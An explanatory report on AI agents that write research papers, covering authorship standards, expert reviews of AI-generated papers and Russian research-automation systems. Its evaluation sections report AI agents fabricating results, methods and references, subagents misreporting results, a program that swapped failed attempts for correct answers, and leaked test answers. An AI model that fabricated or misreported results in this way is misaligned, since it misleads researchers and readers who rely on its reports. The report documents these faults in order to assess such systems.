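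A division of labour may also reflect what a team chose to delegate. *Agentic AI -- Physicist Collaboration in Experimental Particle Physics* (2026) describes an analysis of public data from LEP, a former particle collider at CERN. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex wrote and ran the code, while physicists set the goals, reviewed the output and made the physics decisions. The team chose this cautious arrangement, so the case is not evidence that the agents would have made poor decisions. Similarly, if people kept 10% of the work on the Russian paper, they may have done so by choice or out of necessity.

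### Who answers for the paper

In 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, said that an AI tool cannot be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. Under its position, human authors are responsible for the whole manuscript, including anything a tool produced, and should disclose which tool they used and how. The Internet of Things paper's human authors would therefore be responsible for all of it, including the agent's 90%.

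Authorship depends on what a person contributed as well as how much. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors sets four conditions for an author: contribute substantially to the design, data or analysis; draft the text or revise it critically; approve the final version; and accept accountability for the work. Engineering journals and conferences have their own rules, but these conditions are a useful test. A researcher who chose the cold-store question, revised the conclusions and approved the paper could meet all four in 20 hours. Someone who typed in a topic and submitted the result unread would probably fail the first two, leaving the paper with no qualified author.

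Nguyen argues that credit should depend on how hard a contribution would be to replace. Any capable coding agent could have fixed the routine bugs, but no agent in the project supplied the missing physics. This is fairer than counting lines of code, but it has the odd consequence that the same human insight would earn less credit once agents could provide it too. Nguyen would leave authorship and responsibility with people only until agents can question their own approach. The Committee on Publication Ethics leaves them with people because someone has to answer complaints, correct the paper and bear the consequences if it is wrong, and better agents wouldn't change that.

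Taking responsibility for work includes spending time checking it. Even with the human approvals that Jha and colleagues require in Paper Pilot, an owner who spends one hour on code and experiments that would have taken 80 hours can't have inspected much of that work. An accountable team can therefore reduce c, the time it spends on checking, only so far unless it has another reliable way to find errors.

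Some researchers disclose much more than a percentage. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list the tasks for which they used AI, including copyediting, converting the draft to LaTeX, coding and analysing agents' logs. They also state what each person did, and the core team takes full responsibility for the contents. Readers can therefore tell that people conceived the project and that AI helped with the analysis as well as the presentation.

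*Co-Authoring with AI* (2026) goes further. Its physicist author credits Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with organising the text and producing rapid revisions, and claims the physical intuition and academic direction for the human side. The author also published the complete, unedited conversations behind both the essay and the physics paper it describes, so readers can check this account.

Teams have to save such records as they work. Nguyen published a development log but could not report what the agent had cost, because the session transcripts were deleted before the audit. For the Internet of Things paper, the most useful records would be the instructions people gave, the drafts they rejected, the changes they made to the conclusions and the hours they spent checking. With these, a reader could work out what the 90% measures and whether the remaining 10% included the most important decisions.

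## How good papers written by AI systems are

The April 2026 system's Internet of Things paper is not available to examine, so the best guide to its likely quality is how experts have rated papers from similar systems. They have reviewed well over a hundred, and the verdicts depend heavily on who picked the papers, who judged them and whether the judges could see the code.

### The AI Scientist's workshop submissions

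In the best-known test, in 2025, Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers by The AI Scientist-v2 to an ICLR workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which was for papers about methods that had disappointed in practice. A workshop is a small meeting alongside a conference, usually with a lower standard. This one accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference.

The system came up with the ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the text, and nobody edited the papers. But people chose which ideas, experiments and drafts to keep:

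| Subject of the submitted paper | Ideas generated | Experiments attempted | Drafts written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation (a training technique) | 25 | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise (mistakes in training data) | The same 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Detecting crop pests | 136 | 16 | 6 |
| Total | 161 | 30 | 37 |

They checked whether each idea suited the workshop, whether the code tested it properly and ran without errors, and whether the formatting was correct.

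The reviewers knew that AI had written some of the workshop's 43 submissions, but not which ones. They gave one of the three papers scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means "weak accept" and 7 means "accept". Its average of 6.33 put it in the top 45% of submissions, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. Yamada and colleagues withdrew it because they had decided in advance to withdraw all three. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

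Blind review makes this a fair test of whether the system can write an acceptable workshop paper, but three submissions are too few to show how often it does. At a 70% acceptance rate, about two of three typical papers would be accepted on average, with a 22% chance of one or none. Yamada and colleagues also reviewed the papers themselves and judged none good enough for the main conference.

The system used models that are now old. Its settings list Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 for writing code. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, after the workshop, so the submitted papers probably relied on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

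Yamada and colleagues argue that the filtering only saved money, since the system would have produced the same three papers anyway, among many weaker ones. That is true, but a user without expertise in machine learning would have had at least 37 drafts and no reliable way to pick the best.

### The odds of at least one acceptance

Suppose each paper from a system has a 10% chance of acceptance, and the decisions are independent. The chance that reviewers reject all of ten papers is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Therefore:

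chance of at least one acceptance = 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

The developers could then truthfully announce that their system had written an accepted paper, even though reviewers reject nine out of ten of its papers. A worse system, with a 1% chance per paper, would have almost the same chance of at least one acceptance if it submitted 100 papers (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%). Readers can't tell these two systems apart from a single acceptance unless the developers also report how many papers they submitted.

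Kirgis and colleagues make the same objection to blind review as a test of AI research, because papers are cheap to generate and developers don't have to disclose the rejections. The first version of The AI Scientist cost about $10–15 per paper, so 100 papers would cost at most $1,500. The larger burden would fall on reviewers, who would have to write 300 reviews if each paper got three.

Papers from one system tend to share its weaknesses, so real decisions on them are not fully independent. In the extreme case, where reviewers would accept either all ten papers or none, the chance of at least one acceptance stays at 10%. For a real system, the chance would usually be between 10% and the figure for independent decisions.

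Selection also happens before submission. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that tries to improve on existing papers. It generated about ten ideas for each paper. People rejected some, others failed to beat the existing method, and one succeeded. The report also cites work in which about 5,000 ideas led to 21 genuine innovations (0.4%). Such low success rates make the successful ideas a poor guide to a system's typical output, but they aren't a fault in themselves, because human researchers also discard most of their ideas. The number of attempts behind the Internet of Things paper is unknown.

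### What acceptance leaves out

Acceptance means a few reviewers thought a paper met a venue's standard. They usually judge the text alone. NeurIPS, for example, asks reviewers to examine the main arguments but not to verify every line.

A result is reproducible if someone who repeats the work gets the same result, but a reproducible result can still be wrong. If the cold-store agent tuned its predictions on the test weeks, anyone who reran its code would get the same inflated score. Some tools now automate part of the work of checking reproducibility. According to *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), a system called ReAgent checks whether the code behind an agent's paper matches the described method, and reruns the experiments to verify the numbers.

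Novelty is a separate question too, because a correct and reproducible study may only repeat earlier work.

A paper's usefulness depends on what people can do with its result. The cold-store paper would be useful if it helped operators extend battery life without losing more food. A reviewer can guess whether it would, but only use in real warehouses could confirm that. A paper can also be useful without being very novel, for instance by showing that a popular method fails in freezers.

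### FARS: every paper kept

*FARS* avoids much of the selection problem because Analemma, the company behind the system, kept every paper the system produced. The system ran for 417 hours, or about 17 days, and wrote 166 papers on AI. The run cost about $186,000, or $1,120 per paper, including computing. People supplied nine starting topics but let the system explore others, and 94 of the papers went beyond the original nine.

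In March and April 2026, 55 volunteers wrote 282 valid reviews covering 140 of the papers. They chose papers in their own fields and knew that AI had written them. Unlike most conference reviewers, they could see the code, experiment logs and raw results, and they had to check each paper's claims against these. The instructions were generous in telling reviewers not to penalise short papers and to value a well-tested negative result.

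The reviewers scored papers from 0 to 10 in steps of two, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. The average score was 3.17. About 18% of the scores were 6, and none were 8 or 10.

Sixteen papers (11%) met the threshold by averaging 6, but 14 of them had only one review. No reviewer scored a paper above 6, so a paper could average 6 only if every reviewer gave it a 6, which is much more likely with one reviewer than with three. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, only two met the threshold. If reviewers had given their 6s at random, one or two of those papers would have met it by chance, so the reviews don't identify a group of papers that experts would consistently accept.

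The papers scored highest on presentation, averaging 2.46 out of 4, compared with 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution. The contribution score correlated most strongly with the overall rating (0.74, compared with 0.45 for presentation), so better prose alone would probably not have gotten most of the rejected papers accepted.

Reviewers criticised the experiments more often than anything else, in about 93% of all reviews, including every review with a score of 6. They often wanted more datasets or a wider range of conditions.

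With access to the code, reviewers found more serious faults, recording integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers (28%). Twenty-one reviews described fabricated results, 22 described invented methods or baselines, and 16 described invented references. A reader with only the finished paper would probably have missed many of these.

Some papers were good but small in scope. One, which received scores of 6, 6 and 4, tested a single change to a method for compressing language models. Reviewers liked its clean design and its honest account of a modest accuracy gain that came with drawbacks.

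The researchers also ran an AI reviewer from Stanford on papers from seven systems. FARS averaged 5.00 out of 10, DeepScientist 4.13 and The AI Scientist-v2 2.40. These scores may mean that newer systems write better papers, but DeepScientist and The AI Scientist-v2 had only three papers each, and the AI reviewer rated FARS much higher than the volunteers did. It is also hard to tell how much of any improvement came from better models, because the system description in *FARS* does not name the language models its agents use.

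### Two open questions, graded by experts

Volunteers who review a paper in a few hours may not know its exact subject well. To get more expert judgments, Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Researchers who had written the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

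One question was about the "personas", or characters, that a language model can adopt, and how people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data receives data that differs from what it was built for. A cold-store operator would face the same problem if they moved a prediction program to a different kind of warehouse.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on language models, a separate budget for GPUs and full access to the web. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for a leading conference.

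The experts rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the data paper scored 1. The experts were impressed by the literature reviews and by the agents' ability to run hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments. They thought the agents' early hypotheses were sensible and similar to their own first ideas, but problems arose when those hypotheses began to fail.

| Recurring fault | What happened |
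|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what a good paper needs | The agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings |
| Little creativity in solving problems | When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study |
| Failure to abandon a bad approach | Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards |
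| Poor use of resources | Both finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent |
| Forgetting instructions | Both papers exceeded the page limit, and the agents ignored rules about how long to explore |

The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried several ways to detect a change in the data, failed with each, and argued that no method of that type could work. The human reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy, which means drawing a general conclusion from a few cases.

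The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the experts later found. But it mixed these faults with minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They also gave too much weight to the Stanford reviewer, the same tool that ranked FARS first. It was the most lenient reviewer available to them and had recommended accepting early drafts.

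Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data task with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and it made similar mistakes. This agent found a dataset with real changes in it, a clear improvement. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for testing its best idea thoroughly or writing the paper.

The sample was only two questions. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper whether or not they had found anything, which could have pushed them towards weak negative results. Some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they say this could have affected the design. They released the reviews and logs so that others can check their interpretation. Even so, the papers scored 1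 and 2 out of 6, so the bias would have to be large for either to be acceptable without it.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by the agents to hide or misrepresent results in the final papers. Subagents, which handled smaller tasks for the main agent, made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. This is a much better record than FARS's, though two papers are too few to establish a rate.

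### 936 studies in twelve weeks

From 19 August to 12 November 2026, agents from 35 laboratories posted 936 studies to a shared server and reviewed one another's work. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a platform for sharing research, led the experiment. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes it in detail. People chose the general topics and provided the budgets and computers, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most of the agents' experiments studied small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

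The agents were good at checking numbers. When they recomputed the main findings of studies from the saved output, they reproduced every claim they tested. Of the first laboratory's 62 agents, 20 openly corrected mistakes in their own work before publishing it.

One laboratory's agents founded a journal that handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. Agents that read only the text found the fault in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the authors had disclosed the limitation. A reviewer like this would mark down the cold-store team for admitting that it had tested only one warehouse.

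Reading the code worked better. While the usual reviewers were offline, the journal's editor agent examined the code behind three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own paper and found that the test answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. The agent withdrew the paper.

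The agents were worse at interpreting their results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that no effect existed. But a small study can easily miss a real effect. For example, a test of two sensors in a cold store with only three leaking seals could fail to find a difference between them even if one was much better. Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. One graph showed thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in performance.

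To compare quality, two Gemini models scored 202 of the studies against similar human preprints without knowing who had written them. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, reports these averages out of 10:

| Criterion | Agents' studies | Human preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
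| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The judges are also a weak point because they read only the text. The same project tested 21 text-only AI judges, and all of them failed a basic check that used text with scrambled words. High scores for rigour are therefore less convincing than the successful recalculations.

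A second comparison, on continual learning (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones), found a much larger gap in novelty. Of the 166 human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a phenomenon, compared with 20% of the agents' 125 studies. About 76% of the human papers proposed a solution that beat the best existing method, compared with 11% of the agents' studies.

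These figures exaggerate the difference between people and agents, because only the human papers had passed selection at major conferences. The agents' community also gave negative results as much credit as positive ones, while conferences tend to reward new methods that work. Still, selection is unlikely to fully explain such a large gap. Maier notes that when agents and people studied the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others in the field could use.

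### Better models and the faults that remain

There is good evidence that some faults are disappearing. Yamada and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with 11 models, and their Automated Reviewer generally gave higher scores to papers from newer models. Because the scoring was automated, this is better evidence of improvement in the text than in the science. The case studies provide firmer evidence about engineering. Before seeing the results, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents solved every technical problem except a bug in the software that ran them.

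Gusev and Bernal Neira argue in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) that a weakness measured in one model is evidence only about that model on that date. Such weaknesses have often disappeared in newer models within months. This caution applies to all the results above. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

In mathematics, stronger models have already produced results far beyond the level of workshop papers. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents running an internal model had taken 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents proved that a smooth outside force can make a solution break down in finite time, and a computer checked the proof.

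A result from August is more relevant to the faults in the case studies. An Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain points of a mathematical function all lie on one line. The model chose its own approach, generated more than 600 initial ideas and raised the proven share of points on the line from about 42% to over 66%. By the end of November, AI had produced a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers the original. An agent that can sort through hundreds of ideas on a problem this hard can abandon at least some bad ones.

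However, people had chosen these problems long before, and a proof checker can check whether each step is valid. Most research has neither advantage. Even in mathematics, a correct result may need more work before people can use it. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 036* that nobody yet understands the November proof, so mathematicians are organising to extract a readable argument from it.

Choosing a good question still seems to be harder for agents. In *IdeaTaste* (November 2026), human reviewers rated agents' research ideas about 11 points below human ideas, which averaged about 50. Some of this gap may be due to prejudice against AI, since more than 80% of the reviews of agents' ideas correctly identified them as AI-generated. But about 40% of the reviews of human ideas also attributed them to AI, so human ideas faced some of the same prejudice. Ideas from Llama 4 Scout averaged 22.5 and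 those from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 35.6, which suggests that the choice of model matters here too.

Judgment may improve as quickly as coding if developers can measure it, for example with scores from a reliable reviewer agent. The reviewers in the case studies rejected two bad papers, but the test included no good ones, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers recognised quality or rejected everything.

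Gusev and Bernal Neira tested agents with more freedom to choose their questions. In September 2026, they gave groups of agents a field or topic and told them to make useful progress, without suggesting any ideas. Within weeks, the agents produced notes, draft papers and proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Most came from the newest models then available, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked. They estimate a full review would take months and don't yet know how much of the work is new.

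That result weakens the claim that people must supply agents with every research idea, but much of the work was theoretical, and a computer could check some of it step by step. There is no proof checker for an Internet of Things study. A program can confirm that the cold-store paper reports its numbers correctly, but someone still has to decide whether leaking door seals were worth studying and whether the tested warehouse is similar to those where operators would use the sensors.

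## Other Russian systems that automate research

Several other Russian teams have automated parts of research, and some have published more about their systems than the April 2026 system's developers have. ITMO has two systems for chemistry. Researchers at two universities and Sberbank adapted The AI Scientist to study database queries. Sber, the bank's parent brand, offers scientists an online workspace.

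### ChemCoScientist and CoScientist

ITMO's ChemCoScientist combines language models with specialised models, such as one that predicts a property of a molecule. A language model trained further in a narrow subject can lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and specialised models are poor at anything outside their task. ITMO gave the system several agents to get around both problems. An orchestrator manages the system, a second agent controls the automatic training of specialised models, and others handle particular chemical tasks.

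The user sees a single chat window. ITMO University gives the example of a chemist who wants to make spherical nanomaterials by coprecipitation (forming solids from a solution) without harmful solvents. The system runs a chain of agents and replies with equations and the quantity of each ingredient. A chemist still has to test the recipe in a laboratory.

At that stage, ChemCoScientist could generate and screen small molecules, but internet research and hypothesis testing were still only planned. ITMO News later listed extracting knowledge from chemistry papers as one of the system's functions. Its developers still considered it good only at simple, separate tasks, such as generating a molecule or predicting its properties.

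The same team, led by Anna Kalyuzhnaya, built CoScientist to combine these tasks. It searches the literature, collects a dataset, trains models for the task and filters the resulting molecules by several criteria. ITMO estimates that the literature analysis, data preparation and model training alone can take people about a month.

CoScientist is also designed to reduce the cost of using many agents. Agents that decide for themselves how to cooperate can adapt to different tasks but are expensive to run. A workflow with strict instructions is cheaper to run and more predictable, but it is expensive to develop and suits only a narrow class of tasks. CoScientist uses the flexible agents as a manager that writes a workflow for each new task, drawing on a library of roles such as hypothesis generator and data analyst. Researchers then assess the results, form new hypotheses and adjust the goals.

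In one current test, the system is searching for molecules that could treat multiple sclerosis by blocking proteins involved in the disease. Its code repository, *CoScientist*, includes tools for this type of work, such as molecular docking, which calculates how well a molecule fits a protein. The system chooses a tool by searching a collection of them, much as a literature agent searches for papers. Another ITMO program, FEDOT.MAS, runs the experiments.

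The repository also lists access to OpenAI's services as a requirement. This is the dependence on foreign models that Oseledets warned about.

To test CoScientist, the team wrote more than 300 complex questions about papers in eight fields, including analytical chemistry and biology. The system had to find the answers in published papers. ITMO News reports that it did this "41% better" than top models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-5.

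The 41% gain could be relative or in percentage points. If a comparison model answered half the questions correctly, CoScientist would score 70.5% under the first reading and 91% under the second. ITMO News also doesn't specify whether the other models could search the same papers or had to answer from memory, which would affect the comparison. Both comparison models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The questions tested how well CoScientist finds information, so a high score is not evidence that its molecules work.

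Kalyuzhnaya also says that the combined design doubled efficiency and halved cost. The comparison is with other products that generate multi-agent systems, not with Gemini or ChatGPT. If "efficiency" means the amount of work done for a given sum, the two figures describe the same gain, since halving the cost would double the work done for that sum. The achievement is much larger if "efficiency" means the quality of the results.

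### An AI Scientist for database queries

*Adapting the AI scientist for enterprise* (Fedorov, Lavitskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a system much closer to a full research cycle. The team, from Novosibirsk State University, the Moscow Aviation Institute and Sberbank, adapted The AI Scientist to text-to-SQL, which means turning ordinary-language questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

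Suppose each sensor in the cold store sends a signal every hour to show that it is working, and a manager asks which sensors sent fewer than 24 signals on 14 April. A language model might write:

```
SELECT sensor_id
FROM signals
WHERE day = '2026-04-14'
GROUP BY sensor_id
HAVING COUNT(*) < 24
```

This query runs without an error, but it leaves out any sensor that was dead all day, because a sensor that sent no signals has no rows in the table. The query has to start from a list of all the sensors instead.

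The adapted system looks for ways to make such queries more accurate. In each cycle, it forms a hypothesis, writes code to test it, runs experiments on benchmark datasets, plots the gains and writes a complete paper. The problem suits an agent because a program can quickly score each query by running it and comparing the result with the correct one. However, a faulty query can still pass if the test data doesn't expose its error, as the query above would if every sensor worked on 14 April.

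Fedorov and colleagues report "robust performance" on public and proprietary benchmarks. Such benchmarks measure the accuracy of the queries, so the result is evidence that the experiments produced working methods, but it doesn't establish that the papers are original or well argued.

Each cycle costs less than $5, compared with about $10–15 per paper for the first version of The AI Scientist and $1,120 for FARS. The systems study different problems, so the comparison is rough. Twenty cycles would cost less than $100, though the time people spent checking the 20 papers would probably cost far more.

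The team released its code and the generated papers, so other researchers can rerun the experiments on the public benchmarks and judge the papers themselves, which they can't do with the April 2026 system.

### Sber's workspace and the Innopolis assistant

Sber's platform for scientists leaves more of the work to people. GigaChat's *A Universal Workspace for Researchers* promises that the agent will handle routine tasks "while the researcher makes the decisions". GigaChat is Sber's own family of language models. Some of the platform's functions are available, while others carry the label "soon":

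| Stage | On offer | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Literature | In-depth searches and reviews with references | A model that turns archives and publications into structured knowledge |
| Hypotheses | Generating and ranking hypotheses, with reasons and sources | – |
| Experiments | Specialised tools, such as one that predicts protein stability | Running experiments on connected computing clusters and controlling laboratory instruments |
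| Writing | An editor for LaTeX and Typst (a simpler typesetting system), and a tool for illustrations | – |

GigaAgent, an agent that Sber marks as new, can plan a multi-step task, run tools and save the results to the project. One available tool uses neural operators, neural networks that approximate the solutions of differential equations. In the cold-store study, such a tool could estimate how warm air spreads from a leaking door seal. Researchers could not compare the two types of sensor on a computing cluster from within the project until the announced functions are available.

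Sber also plans a virtual laboratory for SKIF, a large X-ray research facility near Novosibirsk. The agent would set up experiments on a digital twin, a computer model of the facility. If the model is accurate enough, this could reveal a badly designed experiment before it uses time on the real equipment.

According to Sber's *AI for Science*, the assistant runs on a version of GigaChat with extra training in physics, chemistry, biology and computer science. Using a Russian model reduces the risk of losing access. Sber's descriptions list functions but no test results, so readers can't compare the quality of the assistant's reviews or hypotheses with those of other systems.

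Even less is known about the digital research assistant at Innopolis University. In September 2025, Andrey Omelchuk, a deputy minister of science and higher education, announced at the Kazan Digital Week forum that the university would develop it. According to www1.ru, it is supposed to help researchers check existing hypotheses and suggest new ones. It is part of a plan for a digital platform that would bring together research data, experts from the Russian Academy of Sciences and orders from businesses.

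The assistant's current status is unconfirmed, including whether anyone outside the university can use it. Innopolis University also helped to build the April 2026 system, which appeared seven months after the assistant was announced. This is weak evidence that the two projects are connected, especially as the assistant was announced as a tool for working with hypotheses, while the April system's known functions are literature analysis, experiments and formatting.

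### The systems compared by stage

In this table, "unknown" means that a function is unconfirmed, so a system may still have it.

| System | Literature | Hypotheses | Experiments | Writing | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemCoScientist | Extracts knowledge from papers | Proposes molecules; testing of hypotheses was planned | Predicts properties by computer | Unknown | Unknown |
| CoScientist | Searches and analyses papers | Yes | Trains models and filters molecules by computer | Technical specifications; papers unknown | Unknown |
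| AI Scientist for database queries | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Complete papers | Unknown |
| GigaChat for science | Yes | Yes | Specialised tools; cluster experiments announced | Editor and illustrations | Unknown |
| Innopolis research assistant | Unknown | Planned | Checking of hypotheses planned; method unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| April 2026 system | Analyses papers | Unknown | Runs them on cloud servers | Formats papers; share of drafting unknown | Unknown |

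Review is the least documented stage. The original AI Scientist has an Automated Reviewer, but whether the database version still has it is unconfirmed. The joint AIRI–ITMO laboratory plans a reviewer agent. ITMO's DiffResearch, which writes literature reports and runs no experiments, has an agent that judges drafts.

The database system is the closest match to the April system because it is the only other one in the table known to write complete papers from its own experiments. It works on a single, well-defined problem with an automatic score. An Internet of Things study could involve batteries, radio signals or faulty machines, and a system that handled all of these would need to be much more flexible. One paper isn't enough to tell whether the April system is that flexible.

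CoScientist is more ambitious in another way, because laboratories can test its molecules. A molecule that blocked its target protein in a test tube would be stronger evidence than a good review of a paper. ITMO describes the work on multiple sclerosis as a test in progress and has not reported a molecule doing this.

### How Russian researchers use AI

Most Russian researchers use AI for much smaller tasks. In May 2026, the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a university in Moscow, surveyed 1,209 researchers online. CNews reports that 769 worked at universities, 318 at research institutes and 122 at both. According to Российская газета's *Около 85% ученых применяют искусственный интеллект в своей работе* (2026), 85% of respondents used AI, and 99% of those used generative services such as chatbots.

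The newspaper also reports that 68% use these services at least once a week, including 35% who use them daily, and that 32% use them less often. These shares add up to 100%, so they must cover only people who use the services. That would make about 57% of all respondents at least weekly users and 29% daily users.

The most common tasks were finding information, working with scientific literature and translating from Russian. Fewer people used AI to write code, ranging from 32% in the natural and technical sciences to 4% in the humanities. Overall use of AI varied less. It was highest in the social sciences, at 89%, and was 71% even among researchers aged 70 or over.

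A separate HSE study describes what researchers think of the results. Streltsova, Yudin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 leading researchers for *ИИ в российской науке* ("AI in Russian Science") between June and October 2025. They chose candidates by their publication records, and each interview lasted about an hour. Fourteen of the interviewees worked in the natural sciences, and 20 lived in Moscow. The team invited almost 400 people, and many of those who declined said they had no experience with AI or didn't feel qualified to discuss it.

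The interviewees thought AI use in Russian science was still fairly limited, which seems to contradict the figure of 85%. But the survey came later and counted anyone who used AI at all, and the interviewees believed that many colleagues had tried AI on simple tasks. Neither sample reliably represents Russian researchers. The interviewees were unusually successful, and people interested in AI may have been more willing to answer an online survey about it.

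Some of the time savings were large. An archaeologist built a small neural network that finds key points on the outline of an ancient vessel in ten seconds, a job that used to take five minutes. A chemist said that finding new information now took 15 to 30 minutes instead of a working day. These are individual recollections, but the archaeologist's estimate is plausible because the task is simple.

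Every interviewee also named limitations, and none would use AI-written text without serious editing. A sociologist complained that the last 5% of errors caused 95% of the problems. Many doubted that AI could do creative scientific work, and one chemist said it would never go beyond existing knowledge. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against the chemist's prediction, but most of the complaints about errors and checking still apply to systems that write papers.

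The interviewees preferred foreign models to Russian ones. They mentioned ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Perplexity more often than GigaChat, and criticised Russian models for weak English and more frequent hallucinations. This could be a serious obstacle for Sber's platform, since many researchers want to publish in English. GigaChat may have improved since the interviews ended in October 2025.

HSE survey results published by the Moskva news agency in August 2026 show that 39% of researchers who wanted to use generative AI more had trouble paying for foreign services, and 37% found subscriptions too expensive. Lack of skills was the most common barrier, at 48%, and 29% worried about what would happen to data they uploaded, which could include unpublished results.

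The main risks that Streltsova and colleagues recorded were a loss of critical thinking, breaches of research ethics and a flood of papers that people would have to read and review. The interviewees had not yet observed these problems but saw them as possible in the future. Systems that write a paper for $5 make the flood more likely. Сергеева (2026) reports in *Только 14% вузов и научных организаций установили правила работы с ИИ* that 65% of universities and research organisations support the use of AI in research, but only 14% have adopted rules for it.

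Wide use may not make research more effective. In the Gaidar Institute's *A high level of AI usage does not necessarily indicate its effectiveness* (2026), the economist Deni Sugaipov calls the 85% figure "a measure of reach, not effectiveness". He says no statistically significant effect on research has appeared so far, though one may appear later or differ between fields. CNews reports a similar conclusion from HSE, that generative AI noticeably speeds up researchers' work but still has a limited influence on final results. Among users, 52% thought it helped their field develop and 41% had mixed views, but these figures reflect opinions rather than measured output.

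Speeding up literature work alone would have little overall effect, since it took only a fifth of the hours in the invented cold-store project. To test whether an end-to-end system has a larger effect, researchers could give similar projects to teams with and without one, compare the hours people spent, and have experts judge the results without knowing which teams used the system.
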